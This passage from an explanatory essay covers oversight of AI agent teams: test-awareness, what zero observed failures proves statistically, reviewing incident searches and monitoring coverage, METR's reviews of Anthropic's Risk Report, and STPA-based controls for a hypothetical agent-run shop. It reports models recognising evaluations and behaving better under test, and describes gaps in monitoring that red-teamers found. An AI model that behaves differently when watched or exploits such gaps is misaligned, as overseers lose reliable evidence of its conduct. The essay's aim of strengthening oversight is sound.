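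The agents may also behave better in a test than at work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, raised the same concern in March about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which examined whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's system card also reports more signs of awareness of being evaluated in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

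Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Planting false information in the live shop would be more realistic, but it would create the hazard that the company is trying to prevent. The company can supplement the tests more safely by treating every real mismatch as a test result and working out afterwards how long it lasted.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the software makes 300 independent checks and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks with no mismatch.

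Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on the commands. If the lead resumes workers 200 times a day, it could be acting on a false belief twice a day. If one resume in 20 comes just before an irreversible step, and mismatches are equally common at those times, the lead could act on a false belief before such a step once every ten days. That is far too often for a company with only one set of customer records, so it would need more checks or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the lead's beliefs.

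The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent and never miss a mismatch. If the 300 checks came from ten sessions, and a session's beliefs were either right or wrong throughout, the company would effectively have only ten independent checks, and the true mismatch rate could be as high as 26 percent. If each check detects only 80 percent of mismatches, the limit for 300 independent checks rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.

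Anthropic's search for other security incidents shows that a wide search is valuable, but that a clean result does not rule out further incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. The scan relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The people investigating the false belief about isolation therefore did not know about all the tests that had been online.

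Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. By the same formula, though, a search that finds four out of four could still miss slightly more than half of such incidents. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of how many the search misses.

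### Measures for a running system

A structure that passes every test can weaken later, and a company's published safety framework won't show it. The shop could calculate the measures that Carlucci and colleagues suggest for detecting such drift like this:

| Measure | Calculation for the shop | Possible meaning of a worse value |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Share of the worker's commands that the monitor examines | The worker has tools or sessions that the monitor can't see |
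| Time from alert to intervention | Time from a warning until the worker is in a safe state | Approvals are slow, or warnings are waiting among routine messages |
| Agent output against reviewer capacity | Hours needed to review the worker's changes, divided by hours available | Reviews are getting shorter, or a queue is growing |
| Number and age of exceptions | Count of temporary permissions still active, with the age of the oldest | Temporary access has become permanent |

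If the worker submits 60 changes a day and each needs a 20-minute review, the reviews take 20 hours a day. Three reviewers with five hours each have only 15 hours, so either the queue grows by 15 changes a day or the average review shrinks to 15 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues also recommend sampling the quality of reviews, because a company that lets reviews shrink won't see a growing queue.

The other measures can mislead too. If the average response time covers only alerts that someone acted on, it leaves out the ignored ones. The average age of exceptions falls whenever staff grant a batch of new ones, even if the old ones remain.

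Coverage is also hard to interpret. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Roughly half of the text its agents process reaches the main monitor at some point, and after automatic filtering, about 50 sessions a week go to human researchers. Reviewing the most suspicious sessions is worthwhile, but it can't show how many bad sessions the filter missed. To estimate that, reviewers also need a random sample of sessions that raised no alert.

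Publishing such figures in full could help someone find gaps in the monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend publishing summaries and giving the complete data to an auditor who keeps it confidential.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A review by METR shows how much an outside assessor can learn from non-public information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models (behaviour that departs from what their developers intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples missing from the public one, and the examples led them to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

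Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, even if the monitoring stays the same.

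An outside assessor also has a process model, and much of its feedback comes through the company it is assessing. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of weaknesses, but as a result, anyone who read only the public report, however carefully, would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. But Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Direct testing can reveal more than reviewing a document. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

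METR had much wider access, including extensive non-public data, for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. The review covered a different risk from the October finding about monitoring, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that finding.

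### Systems that reorganise themselves

All these checks need a list of controllers, but in some teams of agents that list changes during the work. For example, in Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents began claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead, so a control structure drawn at the start would soon have been out of date.

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that STPA has a basic weakness because analysts have to identify dangerous commands during design, and the number of possible states grows too quickly to examine them all. AI components also change their behaviour, and controllers come to interpret the same situation differently while the system runs.

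His proposed extension, system-theoretic process design, starts from a limited set of normal scenarios. For the shop, these might be "trading", "moving records" and "recovering from a fault". Each scenario has permitted states and transitions, and all controllers use a shared description of the current scenario. Software continually checks whether the controllers' states fit that scenario. If they don't, it suspends normal operation until they do. If it can't identify the current scenario, it allows only conservative actions.

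Harel uses the term "unsafe operational state" for a situation in which controllers no longer agree on the state of the mission. Even a normally safe command can then cause harm. One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS device, which reset it and changed the target coordinates from the enemy's position to the device's own. The device worked as designed, but its mode no longer matched the task.

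Leveson answered this kind of objection long before Harel wrote. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes systems as continually adapting to internal and external changes, so controls have to keep working as the system changes. She borrows Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in the others, as when a company replaces an agent's model but not the monitoring. She recommends that engineers record the assumptions behind their hazard analysis, watch for signs that these no longer hold, and repeat the relevant analysis before a planned change.

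STAMP therefore covers adaptation, and Harel's criticism is stronger against a company that performs STPA once and files the result. STPA also lets analysts group states that lead to the same verdict instead of examining every one. But Harel is right about speed, since Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours just for the modelling in their analysis of a single aircraft, while a team of agents can reorganise in minutes.

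His proposal has drawbacks, some of which he acknowledges. Mechanisms for adapting and recovering add connections between components, coordination and behaviour to verify. People still have to define the scenarios in advance, and conservative actions help only if the process has a safe state. The shared description could also be a common cause of error, like any other shared record.

The shop could combine the two approaches by keeping its safety constraints fixed while the team changes. The database would reject any command to delete the last verified set of records, whichever agent sent it. A new agent could not command others until the platform team had added it to the control structure and it had answered the routine questions correctly. A new kind of command would wait until a person had extended the hazard analysis. These rules would slow the team down, and they work best for dangers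 that software can recognise when a command arrives. A database can check whether a verified copy exists, but not whether the lead understands why the monitor paused the worker.
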